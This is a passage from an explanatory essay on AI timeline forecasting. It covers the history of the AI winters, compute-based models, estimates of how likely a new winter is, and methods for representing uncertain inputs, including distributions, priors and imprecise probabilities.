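Expert systems had problems that faster chips could not solve. They did not learn, made grotesque mistakes on unusual inputs, and needed constant upkeep. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Companies that had hoped to save on experts had to hire new ones. DARPA gave up its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and soon moved its money to high-performance computing. Japan's project ended in the early 1990s without reaching its original goals.

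Haigh describes the years that followed as a two-decade slump. By 2010, English-language books mentioned AI less than a third as often as they had at the peak. Neural network researchers continued their work under other names, such as machine learning and pattern recognition. *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2018) describes the late 1990s as a time of progress behind the scenes, when no one announced large new programmes but computing power kept growing.

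| Episode | The money | The research |
|---|---|---|
| US machine translation, from 1966 | Support ended | Adequate translation took until the mid-2010s |
| British AI, from 1973 | Support ended at most universities until 1983 | Continued at a few universities |
| US speech recognition, 1974 | DARPA cancelled its contract | The laboratory's methods later reached commercial products |
| Lisp machines, 1987 | The market collapsed | The same programs ran on cheaper computers |
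| Self-driving vehicles, 1987 | DARPA dropped its flagship project | Carnegie Mellon's part became a foundation for later work |
| Expert systems, 1990s | Most suppliers failed | The approach itself stalled |

Funding and research stalled together only in machine translation and expert systems. In other areas, funding fell much more than progress did. Grace's 2013 study also supports this, since most of the algorithmic progress it measured came before deep learning.

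### Whether the winters refute compute-based models

If the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, it grows about 700-fold between 1974 and 1993. AI disappointed its funders at both ends of that period. A forecaster in 1974 who expected each doubling to bring a fixed amount of progress towards human-level AI would have been badly wrong. So would one who extrapolated from the pace of improvement in expert systems in the early 1980s.

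*The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) offers a more formal version of this argument. It describes three limits on any approach to AI: what its programs can represent, how much computation they need, and how much data they need to produce reliable results. An approach is in a "winter regime" when at least two of these limits constrain it at once. More computation eases only some of them. For example, a single-layer neural network of the kind researchers built in the 1960s cannot learn certain simple logical rules, however long it trains. The definition describes fragility and, as the paper says, is not a historical law, but it shows why one coefficient may not be enough to forecast progress.

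Forecasters had already tried to predict AI from hardware alone. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, estimated in *Mind Children* (1988) that matching the brain would take about 10^13 operations per second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. The supercomputers arrived on time, but human-level AI did not come with them. By 1998 he had raised the requirement tenfold and expected cheap enough machines in the 2020s. His hardware forecasts were good, but he wrongly expected the software to be ready when the hardware was, and he made no allowance for the computation needed to train it.

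Defenders of compute-based models reply that computers in both winters were far too weak. The Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of the late 1970s, performed about 100 million operations per second, according to *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem* (2016). At that speed, training GPT-3, which took about 3×10^23 FLOP, would take about 100 million years. In a year, a Cray-1 could perform about 3×10^15 FLOP, nineteen orders of magnitude short of Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. Her model would therefore have predicted failure in the 1970s, even though leading researchers at the time expected success.

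This is a good answer to the claim that the winters refute such models, but it isn't a successful prediction, because Cotra chose her anchors decades later, knowing what had happened. A favourable comparison with old hardware also doesn't show when AI will arrive. The 2016 review dismissed talk of another winter because of its hardware figures, and its author then forecast human-level AGI for the end of 2017, give or take a year.

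Moravec had a better reply. He estimated in 1998 that a typical AI program had run on about a million instructions per second from 1960 until 1990. Computers became far cheaper over those thirty years, but laboratories bought more of them for more people instead of giving each program more power. If he was right, the computation behind the best systems, which is the quantity in the core formula, hardly changed. The winters are then weak evidence about whether computation drives progress, since nobody had tried using much more of it. They do show that spending is a separate term, which can stay flat or fall for reasons unrelated to chips.

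Funding has also changed since the 1970s, when a few officials could end most of the field's support with a handful of decisions. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at $720 billion to $740 billion for 2026. At that rate they spend the whole budget of the Strategic Computing Initiative in about twelve hours, without adjusting for inflation. Their customers also pay for the results, which few people did in 1973. One damning report would not be enough to stop this spending. But four companies are still a small number of funders, and they answer to shareholders.

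### Dates that keep receding

In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, expected that machines would be able to do any human job in an organisation within "much less than 25 years". *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) describes a repeating cycle in which apparent breakthroughs lead to forecasts like his, which attract funding until progress stalls and funders withdraw. On this account, a winter depends on the gap between results and promises, so it can follow respectable progress if the promises were large enough.

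Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to the 1950s. The most common predictions placed it 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. They found no support for the old joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. In a talk on the paper, Armstrong concluded that forecasters should widen their error bars.

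The paper also reported that experts' predictions looked like everyone else's, and people still repeat this. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the finding to a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority or something else, such as a model, but the analysis treated it as showing whether the forecaster was an expert. Moravec was counted as both an expert and a non-expert. Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the forecaster's occupation.

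| Group | Predicted AI 10 to 25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Each percentage is based on very small numbers, but the tendency appears in every group except the last. It is much weaker among ordinary AI researchers than among people who had chosen to work on AGI. Published predictions are also a skewed sample, since someone who expects AI in twenty years has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in two hundred. Most of the computer scientists Michie surveyed in the 1970s did not expect human-level AI by 2014. His survey covered far more people than the known public predictions of the time, but the dataset counts it as a single entry.

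A compute-based forecast is harder to push back in this way. With a fixed gap and a fixed growth rate, the wait shortens by a year every year, and the date can move later only if the forecaster publicly changes an input. Since about 2020, forecast dates have instead moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues find this shift in surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models, and report that the median in the largest survey of AI researchers came forward by 13 years between one round and the next. These methods are not fully independent, because survey respondents and market traders have all seen the same chatbots. But a habit of saying "twenty years from now" would have moved the dates later.

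### A winter as a switch in the model

A forecaster can account for AI winters and still use the formula. In some simulated futures, effective compute grows at its normal rate until a winter begins, then grows more slowly for several years.

Take the usual gap of twelve orders of magnitude and growth of 1.03 orders a year, which gives a wait of 11.7 years. Suppose a winter begins in year five, lasts seven years and cuts growth to 0.3. Those seven years cover 2.1 orders of magnitude. The other 9.9 take 9.6 years at the normal rate, so the wait comes to 16.6 years, about five years longer. In general,

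**delay = length of the winter × (1 − slow rate ÷ normal rate)**

provided the winter ends before AI reaches the target. It makes no difference when the winter begins, unless it begins so late that AI gets there first.

A rate of 0.3 means that effective compute doubles each year. That is roughly what would happen if spending stopped growing, chips kept improving at their recent rate of 1.49-fold a year, and algorithms improved about 1.3-fold a year, Cotra's old figure. This is milder than the word "winter" suggests. The delay is similar to the four to seven years that Whitfill and colleagues projected for month-long tasks from a gradual slowdown in computing.

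The delay depends most on how long the slump lasts. The same formula gives a delay of 14 years if the slump lasts 20 years, as the one after 1987 did by Haigh's account, but only seven years if growth stops altogether for seven years.

Algorithmic progress would probably slow along with spending. In a comment on the forum essay *The Prospect of an AI Winter*, Barnett suggested that algorithmic progress may come from a growing number of experiments, which a shortage of hardware or researchers could prevent. A simulation in which spending collapses but algorithms keep improving threefold a year would underestimate how much a winter slows progress.

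### How likely a winter is in any one year

Two AI winters in seventy years suggest a 2.9 per cent chance each year that a new one begins. With so few events, this estimate is extremely imprecise. If winters begin at random, a standard 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.3 to 10 per cent a year. Even that interval is valid only if the right events were counted as winters.

The next table shows some other ways to count. Haigh would count only the winter after 1987. A forecaster could leave out the two decades of slump, when a new winter could hardly begin, or count only boom years (1956 to 1974, 1980 to 1987, and since 2012), since a winter has to follow a boom. Another option is to count each of nine setbacks often listed among AI's failures, such as the ALPAC report and the fall of the Lisp machine. The last two columns assume that the seven-year slowdown described above happens at most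 once. The delay is an average over all simulated futures, including those without a winter.

| What one counts | Yearly chance | Chance that a winter begins within 11.7 years | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One winter in 50 years | 2.0% | 21% | 1.0 years |
| Two winters in 70 years | 2.9% | 29% | 1.3 years |
| Two winters in 39 boom years | 5.1% | 46% | 2.1 years |
| Nine setbacks in 70 years | 12.9% | 80% | 3.8 years |

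Counting setbacks is the least convincing choice, because most of them affected only one branch of the field and several were parts of the same winter. The other three choices leave the median date unchanged, because fewer than half of the simulated futures contain a winter. They do lengthen the late tail. With two winters in seventy years, more than a fifth of the futures are delayed by the full five years.

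One could also argue that only the years since 2012 are relevant, because private companies now pay for the research and deep learning works. Those fourteen years contain no winters. Taken literally, that makes the yearly chance of a winter zero, which nobody should believe. Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, gives 1 in 16, or about 6 per cent, and another common correction gives 3.6 per cent. Although this period was chosen to show that winters are over, it gives a higher figure than the full history does, purely because it is short.

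The chance of an AI winter is probably not the same every year. *What happens if we have another AI winter* quotes Kokotajlo's argument that the cost of the largest training run rose by two and a half orders of magnitude between 2020 and 2025, and that repeating this would mean a $500 billion run in 2030. He thinks companies couldn't afford it, so if AI has not transformed the economy by then, he expects "a bit of an AI winter" and a long tail of later arrival dates. On his view, the risk is low now and jumps around 2030. A single run at that price would take about two thirds of what the four companies plan to spend on everything in 2026, so there does seem to be a limit, though companies have come closer to it than many people expected. In 2023, another commenter on the forum essay thought $100 billion runs would be unaffordable because they would cost three times Google's entire research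 budget.

The possibility of an AI winter matters less to a forecast made at the end of 2026 than to one made in 2020. If effective compute has kept growing by 1.03 orders of magnitude a year, fewer than five of the original 11.7 years remain. With a 2.9 per cent chance each year that a winter begins, the chance that one begins in that time is about 13 per cent, and this risk adds about six months to the average wait.

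### Published odds and the evidence of 2026

The best-known estimate is in *The prospect of an AI winter* (Grunewald, 2023), which gives a 5 per cent chance of a winter by 2030, defined as a fall of at least half in yearly global investment in AI. Grunewald argued that earlier winters came because AI failed to produce impressive results, whereas by 2023 it was producing impressive results that people used. He thought the most likely causes of a new winter were that scaling would stop working, that models would prove unable to handle anything unlike their training data, or that good data would run out.

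Grunewald's 5 per cent is about 0.7 per cent a year, a quarter of the rate implied by two winters in seventy years. Commenting on the essay two years before criticising AI 2027, titotal put the chance of such a fall in investment above 30 per cent, or about 5 per cent a year. But titotal would not have called it a winter, because the dot-com crash probably met the same definition and internet use kept growing. titotal thought an "AI autumn" more likely, with steady investment, wide use and fewer advances. Grunewald agreed that his definition was permissive and said he had chosen it to be generous to people who expected a winter.

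People could also cause a winter deliberately. The play-money market *Will humans deliberately cause an AI winter before 2030?* has stood at 18 per cent. For it to resolve yes, polls in three rich countries must also show that most people see AI as a threat to humanity. The number deserves little weight, because few people have traded in the market and its creator will judge the outcome partly subjectively. But it does cover deliberate action, which the historical rate leaves out, although what Congress did in 1973 came close to that.

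So far, events have favoured Grunewald. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fitzgerald, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Progress has also sped up, with time horizons doubling in under four months. This faster progress removes the usual trigger for a winter, which in both earlier episodes was the complaint that AI could not do what its promoters had claimed.

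Investors are nervous all the same. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Amazon's free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year, and that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 per cent in a day even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Microsoft's finance chief said the company still had more demand than it could supply. Stringham (2026) cites a November survey of fund managers in *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it*, in which 52 per cent expected at least one of the biggest spenders on AI infrastructure to announce a cut within six months.

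Economists at Cambridge and London Business School went further, using a language model to score 170 years of articles in *The Economist* for signs of speculation. *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that they put the probability of an AI bubble in September 2026 at 97 per cent. *AI Bubble Odds as High as 97%, Study Finds* (The Intellectualist, 2026) points out that this is the top of their range. The estimate also concerns share prices, which can fall a long way while companies keep buying chips.

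Even a collapse in spending might not slow AI by much. If the four companies halved their 2026 budgets, they would still spend about $365 billion, nearly one and a half times what they spent in 2024, and the chips they already own would keep running. A footnote to *The Prospect of an AI Winter* records that corporate investment in AI fell by 49 per cent from 2014 to 2015, one point short of Grunewald's threshold. This happened during the deep learning boom, and hardly anyone remembers it as a winter. The switch in the model represents several years in which computation and algorithms both grow at a fraction of their usual pace, and neither Grunewald's 5 per cent nor titotal's 30 per cent is an estimate of that.

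## Ways to represent a coefficient whose distribution is unknown

A timeline model also needs the chance of an AI winter, which historical data do not provide. Forecasters can represent such a number in several ways, and their choice changes the forecast even when it adds no information. To compare these methods, suppose again that the gap is twelve orders of magnitude, that hardware and spending close 0.56 orders of magnitude a year, and that algorithms improve by a yearly factor between 1.3, Cotra's figure, and 3.0, the figure Alexander used to correct her. The wait is 17.9 years at the slowest rate and 11.6 at the fastest.

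### Four averages and a long tail

A forecaster with no reason to prefer either end might report the middle, but the middle depends on what one averages.

| What one averages | The two values | Average | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly factors | 1.3 and 3.0 | 2.15 | 13.5 |
| Yearly growth in orders of magnitude | 0.114 and 0.477 | 0.296 | 14.1 |
| Waits | 17.9 and 11.6 years | 14.8 years | 14.8 |
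| Doubling times of algorithmic efficiency | 2.64 and 0.63 years | 1.64 years | 16.2 |

Averaging the waits gives a later date than averaging the growth rates because growth is in the denominator.

The late tail is more sensitive to the choice of distribution than the middle. Suppose total growth is uniformly distributed between 0.67 and 1.03 orders of magnitude a year. Then add a 10 per cent chance of a permanent slowdown, in which growth is uniformly distributed between zero and 0.67.

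| Wait in years | No slowdown | 10 per cent chance of a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 14.1 | 14.4 |
| 95th percentile | 17.4 | 35.8 |
| 99th percentile | 17.8 | 179 |
| Mean | 14.3 | infinite |

The mean is infinite because halving the growth rate doubles the wait. Growth between 0.05 and 0.1 is half as likely as growth between 0.1 and 0.2, but the waits are twice as long, so both ranges add the same amount to the mean, and there are infinitely many such ranges as growth approaches zero. This is easy to miss in a simulation because the simulated mean is always finite, though it can change a lot from one run to the next. Medians and percentiles do not have this problem.

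The late tail also affects how much new data reduces uncertainty. The AI Futures Project told a reader that it expected another year of data to reduce its uncertainty on average, but that signs of slower progress might increase it. One reason it gave was that computation and labour grow more slowly in later years, which spreads the same probability over more years.

### Point values and sensitivity tests

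The simplest method is to enter one value, such as a twofold improvement a year, which gives 14.0 years, and then vary the inputs one at a time. This can mislead when inputs interact, as they can if the model has a ceiling like Cotra's that limits the savings from better algorithms to a factor of 1,000.

| Algorithmic progress | Wait without the ceiling | Wait with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x a year | 17.9 years | 17.9 years |
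| 3.0x a year | 11.6 years | 16.2 years |

If a forecast assumes slow progress and a ceiling, changing only the rate of progress to the faster one moves the predicted date 1.7 years earlier, and removing only the ceiling doesn't change it. Making both changes moves the date 6.3 years earlier.

A global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together and attributes the spread in results to individual inputs and their interactions. If the four cases in the table are equally likely, the rate of progress alone accounts for about 60 per cent of the variance in the wait, the ceiling alone for about 20 per cent, and the interaction between them for the rest. Such an analysis would have drawn attention to Cotra's ceilings. However, it requires a probability distribution for every input, so it cannot replace the missing one. It also cannot rank a variable that the model leaves out.

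### A precedent from astronomy

Astronomers had a similar problem with the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy by multiplying seven factors, such as the share of habitable planets on which life begins. Using one best guess for each factor often gives a large number, which makes it puzzling that nobody has found any sign of other civilisations (the Fermi paradox). Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the paradox comes from using these point values.

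"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" compares single values with distributions using a made-up equation of nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2. If every factor takes its middle value of 0.1, the chance of a civilisation at any one star is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it contains none is less than 1 in 10^43. If each factor is instead drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time. The expected number of civilisations is still 100, but a few very crowded galaxies account for much of that average.

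Sandberg and colleagues then put ranges on the real factors, based on their reading of the science. The mean number of civilisations was 27 million, but the median was 0.32. To rely less on their own judgement, they also drew each factor from other researchers' published estimates. This gave a 30 per cent chance of fewer than one civilisation, compared with 52 per cent from their own ranges.

A forecaster could do the same with algorithmic progress. The five published estimates that do not measure catching up with existing models are yearly factors of 1.57, 2.1, 2.7, 6 and 10. Drawing from them with equal probability gives a median wait of 12.2 years and a 40 per cent chance of a wait under ten years. But the studies measured different things, so this method treats a disagreement about definitions as random variation.

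The precedent supports using distributions more strongly than it supports trusting the resulting percentages. Sandberg and colleagues wanted to show only that an empty galaxy should not surprise anyone. Their uncertainty about the origin of life was so wide that making life start ten billion times more readily barely changed the result. They also treated the factors as uncorrelated in their main analysis, and found only a modest effect from the two kinds of correlation they tested. A timeline forecast needs more precise probabilities, since a government may act differently on a 10 per cent chance than on a 30 per cent one, and the shape of the distribution can easily change the estimate by that much.

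### Judgement inside a distribution

Forecasters often choose a 10th and a 90th percentile for a coefficient and fit a lognormal distribution to them. A lognormal is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so it never falls below zero and has a long upper tail. If the percentiles for a yearly growth factor are 1.3 and 3.0, the forecaster must still decide whether the lognormal describes the factor itself or the yearly growth in orders of magnitude. If it describes the factor, the median wait is 14.1 years and the chance of a wait under ten years is 0.7 per cent. If it describes the growth in orders of magnitude, the median is 15.2 years and the chance is 3.5 per cent. Both versions have the same 80 per cent interval, 11.6 to 17.9 years, but the second makes a wait under ten years five times as likely.

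Epoch AI's Direct Approach, a 2023 forecasting model, shows that a formal model can rely heavily on judgement. It uses a scaling law to estimate how much computation it would take to train a model whose scientific writing a judge could not easily tell from a human expert's. The estimate depends on how much text the judge must read before deciding, and on how much more text a human judge needs than a perfect reasoner would. Epoch AI's staff set both numbers in an internal poll. Their 80 per cent interval for the length of text was 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (words or parts of words). They thought a human judge would need about 53 times as much text as a perfect one, and called this perhaps the most subjective input.

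This method yields an upper bound, since AI might transform science without imitating scientists perfectly. To get something closer to a central estimate, Epoch AI moved the whole distribution towards 10^25 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest training run at the time:

**log10 of new requirement = 25 + 5/7 × (log10 of old requirement − 25)**

Epoch AI's adjustment lowers a requirement of 10^32 FLOP to 10^30, and one of 10^39 to 10^35. If effective compute grows at a constant rate from 10^25, the adjustment shortens the time needed to reach any requirement by two sevenths, for example from 14 years to ten. Epoch AI explained why it lowered the requirement but not why it chose that fraction.

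The algorithmic coefficient in the Direct Approach also combines data with opinion. The simulation starts from measured progress in computer vision, centred on 0.55 orders of magnitude (about 3.5-fold) a year, and multiplies that rate by a polled guess about how well it carries over to transformative AI. The median guess of about 0.66 reduces progress to 2.3-fold a year. The ceiling on the total saving comes from another poll and has a median of about 160,000-fold. Cotra had made the same two adjustments, though her ceilings were lower.

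Epoch AI published these inputs, so others could test them. Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* (2024) describes what happened when a research group changed the inputs in the interactive version, which had a median of 2033.

| Change | New median |
|---|---|
| Human judges need 5 to 100 times as much text as a perfect judge, instead of 6.6 to 433 | 2039 |
| Human judges need only 2 to 5 times as much | 2076 |
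| AI must fool the judge for ten times as long | 2057 |

The group had no strong intuitions about the right values and found none of these settings wildly implausible. Changes in the other direction moved the median much less. The model already assumed that a run of 10^25 FLOP had not been enough, so there was little room for earlier dates.

### Rates that change and inputs that move together

Hobbhahn asked in 2022 for halving times that change over the course of a forecast. If algorithmic progress slows steadily from 3.0x to 1.3x a year over the next ten years and then stays there, the wait is 15.2 years. If it speeds up from 1.3x to 3.0x instead, the wait is 13.4 years.

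A forecaster can also let the rate vary at random. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for 53 technologies. In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks are correlated over time. They tested the model by making forecasts from only the data available at various past dates and comparing them with what happened next. The errors for different technologies and time spans followed one common distribution, so a forecaster can use past errors to estimate the likely error of a new forecast.

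Nobody has a record like that for algorithms. In the simplest version of such a model, with independent shocks of standard deviation K and m years of past data, the error after T years has a variance of

**K² × (T + T²/m)**

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from not knowing the average rate. With eleven years of data and a forecast of fourteen years, the second term makes up 56 per cent of the total. If algorithms improve at a new rate each year, drawn independently from the range between 1.3x and 3.0x, fast and slow years offset each other and the 80 per cent interval for the wait shrinks to little more than a year. A forecaster who treats uncertainty about the average rate as yearly noise will therefore be much too confident.

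Positive correlation between inputs widens the forecast interval. Suppose the growth of physical computation is also uncertain, with 10th and 90th percentiles of 2.5x and 5.2x a year. The 80 per cent interval for the wait is 11.0 to 19.6 years if this growth varies independently of algorithmic progress, and 10.1 to 23.4 years if the two rise and fall together.

When no one knows the correlation, one can still set limits. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains, if two events have probabilities p and q, then

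**the larger of 0 and p + q − 1 ≤ chance of both ≤ the smaller of p and q**

If computation and algorithms both grow at rates in the slowest tenth of their ranges, the wait would be at least 23.4 years. The chance of this is 1 per cent if the two rates are independent, but it could be anywhere from 0 to 10 per cent if nothing is known about how they are related.

### Mixtures and unknown errors

A forecaster who is unsure of a model's structure needs more than one model. They might give half the weight to a model in which algorithms can improve indefinitely and half to one that caps the improvement at a thousandfold. The median wait is then 16.2 years, compared with 14.1 under the uncapped model alone, and it stays at 16.2 until the uncapped model has more than 62 per cent of the weight. A mixture makes disagreement about structure visible, but forecasters usually choose the weights by intuition,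 and any structure that nobody has written down gets a weight of zero.

One can also mix people's forecasts. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, argues that everyone should hold a broad distribution because well-informed people continue to disagree. Ord thinks a mixture of forecasts that Kokotajlo, Cotra and the economist Ege Erdil made in 2023 would be reasonable. His own median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80 per cent interval from 3 to 100 years ahead.

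Averaging forecasters' probabilities can also create correlations that none of them assumed. Suppose one forecaster gives fast growth in computation and fast algorithmic progress a one-third chance each, another gives them a two-thirds chance each, and each forecaster treats them as independent. The average chance of each is one half, which would imply a 25 per cent chance of both under independence, but averaging the forecasters' joint probabilities gives 28 per cent. The higher figure may be an improvement if computation and algorithmic progress are in fact linked, but it comes from the forecasters' disagreement and not from evidence about the link.

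No mixture covers mistakes that nobody has thought of, so some forecasters adjust the final result. Halstead subtracted about ten percentage points from his model's chances of an Automated Coder (AC) by 2030 and by 2035. Giving a 12 per cent chance to some unknown obstacle that delays an AC past both dates would have roughly the same effect. In December 2025, Lifland also moved his median later. These adjustments assume that unknown errors mostly make forecasts too early. The errors critics found in the AI 2027 model did make its forecasts too early, but METR's assessment of Anthropic then surprised the same forecasters in the other direction. Kokotajlo kept his median in December and widened the distribution on both sides, which depends less on guessing the direction of the error.

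The next table shows these methods applied to the same problem. Unless noted otherwise, yearly growth in orders of magnitude is equally likely to take any value in its range.

| Representation | Median wait | 80 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| One value, 2.0x a year | 14.0 years | none |
| Equal chances across the range | 14.1 years | 12.0 to 17.0 years |
| Lognormal yearly factor, with the ends as 10th and 90th percentiles | 14.1 years | 11.6 to 17.9 years |
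| New rate every year | 14.1 years | 13.5 to 14.7 years |
| Lognormal factors for algorithms and computation, independent | 14.1 years | 11.0 to 19.6 years |
| Lognormal factors for algorithms and computation, moving together | 14.1 years | 10.1 to 23.4 years |
| Half the weight on a thousandfold ceiling | 16.2 years | 12.5 to 17.0 years |
| 12 per cent chance of an unknown obstacle | 14.5 years | 12.1 years to an unknown date |

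Most of the medians agree because the methods share the same central rate. The intervals range from just over one year to more than thirteen, so a reader who sees only a median learns very little about which assumptions produced it.

### Forecasting from failed attempts

One method needs no figure for algorithmic progress at all. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and heard each year only how much effort had gone into it and that AGI had not yet arrived. In the simplest version, as Epoch AI explains in a guide to the method, each calendar year is a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. After n failures,

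**chance of success in the next trial = 1 ÷ (N + n/v)**

Here 1/N is the estimated chance of success on the first trial, and v sets how slowly failures reduce the estimate. Davidson usually set v to 1.

Laplace's rule is the special case in which N is 2 and v is 1. After the 64 failed years that Davidson counted up to 2020, it gives AGI a 1 in 66 chance of arriving in the next year and a 20 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2036. But it also implies that when research began in 1956, AGI had a 50 per cent chance of arriving within a year and a 91 per cent chance within ten, which is absurd for such an ambitious project.

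Davidson therefore looked at how often comparable efforts had succeeded, such as attempts by serious scientific fields to build an ambitious technology. He settled on a first-year chance of 1 in 300, with a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, though he called all the supporting arguments fairly weak. With v at 1, the chance of success within the next m years is

**m ÷ (N + n + m − 1)**

This method gives a 4.2 per cent chance (16 ÷ 379) of AGI in the 16 years to 2036. The 64 failures lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, so a low forecast from this method mainly reflects how hard AGI looked before anyone had tried.

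Davidson also tried counting trials by researchers' work and by growth in the computation used for AI, rather than by years. His central estimate rose to 8 per cent with the first and 15 per cent with the second, because both were growing so fast that many trials would fit into a few years. He gave these two versions and the one based on years a weight of 30 per cent each, and gave the remaining 10 per cent to the possibility that AGI is impossible. The combined probability of AGI by 2036 was about 8 per cent, and other inputs he found plausible gave results from 1 to 18 per cent.

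Forecasters can also update the method's weights by comparing how probable each version made the failures so far. Laplace's rule assigned 64 straight failures a probability of 1.5 per cent, while the version starting at 1 in 300 assigned them 82 per cent. If both start with equal weight, Laplace's rule ends up with less than 2 per cent of the total. Forecasters could reweight compute-based models in the same way if each model assigned a probability to something they can already observe.

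Davidson acknowledged that his method leaves out evidence of how close AI is to the goal, and that some people would consider this the most important evidence. He expected the omission to make the method's near-term forecasts too high. By the end of 2026, the omitted evidence suggested they were too low. After six more years without AGI, the calendar-year version gives a 2.6 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. The figure is this low because the method's hypothetical forecaster, who is isolated from news of AI progress, doesn't know that AI now does research. The method is a reasonable starting point for someone with no other information, but forecasters now have a great deal of it.

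### Whether one distribution can express ignorance

All these methods end with a single distribution. Many Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief and revise them as evidence arrives, think that is enough, even under deep uncertainty. Someone who knows nothing about a coin and someone who has seen it land heads in about half of a hundred tosses can both give heads a probability of one half, but one more toss will move the first person's estimate a lot and the second's very little. The distribution therefore reflects how much evidence supports a probability, because it determines how far new evidence will move that probability. Likewise, two forecasters might both give a 48 per cent chance of AI within 14 years, yet react very differently to a new measurement of algorithmic progress.

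This reply still requires a starting distribution. A common choice is a flat prior, which gives equal probability to equal intervals. Jake Chandler, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, pointed out that a prior that is flat on a quantity X is not flat on 1/X, even though both describe the same thing. A growth rate and a doubling time are related in this way. In the test problem, a wait of 14 years or less requires algorithmic efficiency to at least double each year, and the chance of that depends on whether the flat prior is on the growth rate or the doubling time.

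| Flat prior on | Median wait | Chance of 14 years or less |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly factor | 13.5 years | 59% |
| Yearly growth in orders of magnitude | 14.1 years | 48% |
| Logarithm of that growth | 15.2 years | 32% |
| Doubling time | 16.2 years | 18% |

All four priors represent ignorance about a number between 1.3 and 3.0, but one makes early arrival more than three times as likely as another. A Bayesian can defend the third prior because it gives the same answer for growth rates and doubling times. However, it is not flat on the yearly factor, and nothing in the data requires the forecaster to treat rates and doubling times alike. The choice of scale is a substantive assumption that a forecaster should defend like any other.

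### Keeping a set of distributions

Imprecise probability keeps all the priors instead of choosing one. The forecaster reports the lowest and highest probabilities they give, here 18 and 59 per cent, and updates each distribution separately when evidence arrives. A range of 0 to 100 per cent then represents complete ignorance, while heads on a coin known to be fair still has a probability of exactly 50 per cent.

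When a set of probability distributions ranks the options in different ways, choosing between them requires a decision rule. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several such rules using bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28 and 70 per cent. Four of the paper's six bets are enough to show how the rules differ.

| Bet | Pays on heads | Pays on tails | Expected value at 28% heads | Expected value at 70% heads |
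|---|---|---|---|---|
| On heads | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 |
| On tails | 0 | 4 | 2.88 | 1.20 |
| Mixed | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| Sure payment | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |

- **Gamma-maximin** picks the option with the best worst-case expected value, which is the sure payment.
- **Gamma-maximax** picks the one with the best best-case expected value, the bet on tails.
- **E-admissibility** keeps every option that is best under at least one distribution in the set. The bets on heads and tails and the mixed bet all qualify, but the sure payment doesn't, because some other bet always beats it.
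- **Maximality** drops an option only if one particular alternative beats it under every distribution. It keeps all four.

To apply these rules to the forecast, suppose a precaution costs 30 and prevents a loss of 100 if AI arrives within 14 years. Without it, the expected loss is between 18 and 59. Gamma-maximin recommends the precaution, gamma-maximax recommends going without, and the other two rules allow either. The philosopher Jon Williamson objects that imprecise probabilities lead to this kind of paralysis. Defenders reply that the evidence does not settle the matter and that a theory should be able to express that.

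How serious the objection is depends on the decision. If the precaution costs 10, it is worth buying under every distribution in the set, and if it costs 70, it is not worth buying under any of them. The range from 18 to 59 per cent fails to guide the choice only when the cost lies between those limits. Troffaes also assumes that the decision does not affect the outcome, which is true of a coin but may not be true of AI if the decision is whether to restrict it. (Robust planning, which looks for actions that do tolerably well in many futures, is another way to act on a range.)

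Imprecise probabilities cause further trouble in sequences of decisions. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines someone who has no idea how a coin is biased and is offered two bets, one after the other. One loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. Each bet alone has an expected value between −10 and 15, so refusing it seems permissible, yet taking both guarantees a profit of 5. Elga argued that no rule for imprecise probabilities could require taking at least one of the bets. Other philosophers found a rule that does, and he conceded the point in an erratum, though the rule gives odd advice in other cases.

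The set can also be too broad for a forecaster to learn from evidence. If it contains every probability for a hypothesis, from 0 to 1, ordinary evidence never narrows that range, because any final probability can be reached from some starting probability in the set. A forecaster who wants to learn from new measurements must therefore exclude some distributions at the start, which again requires judgement.

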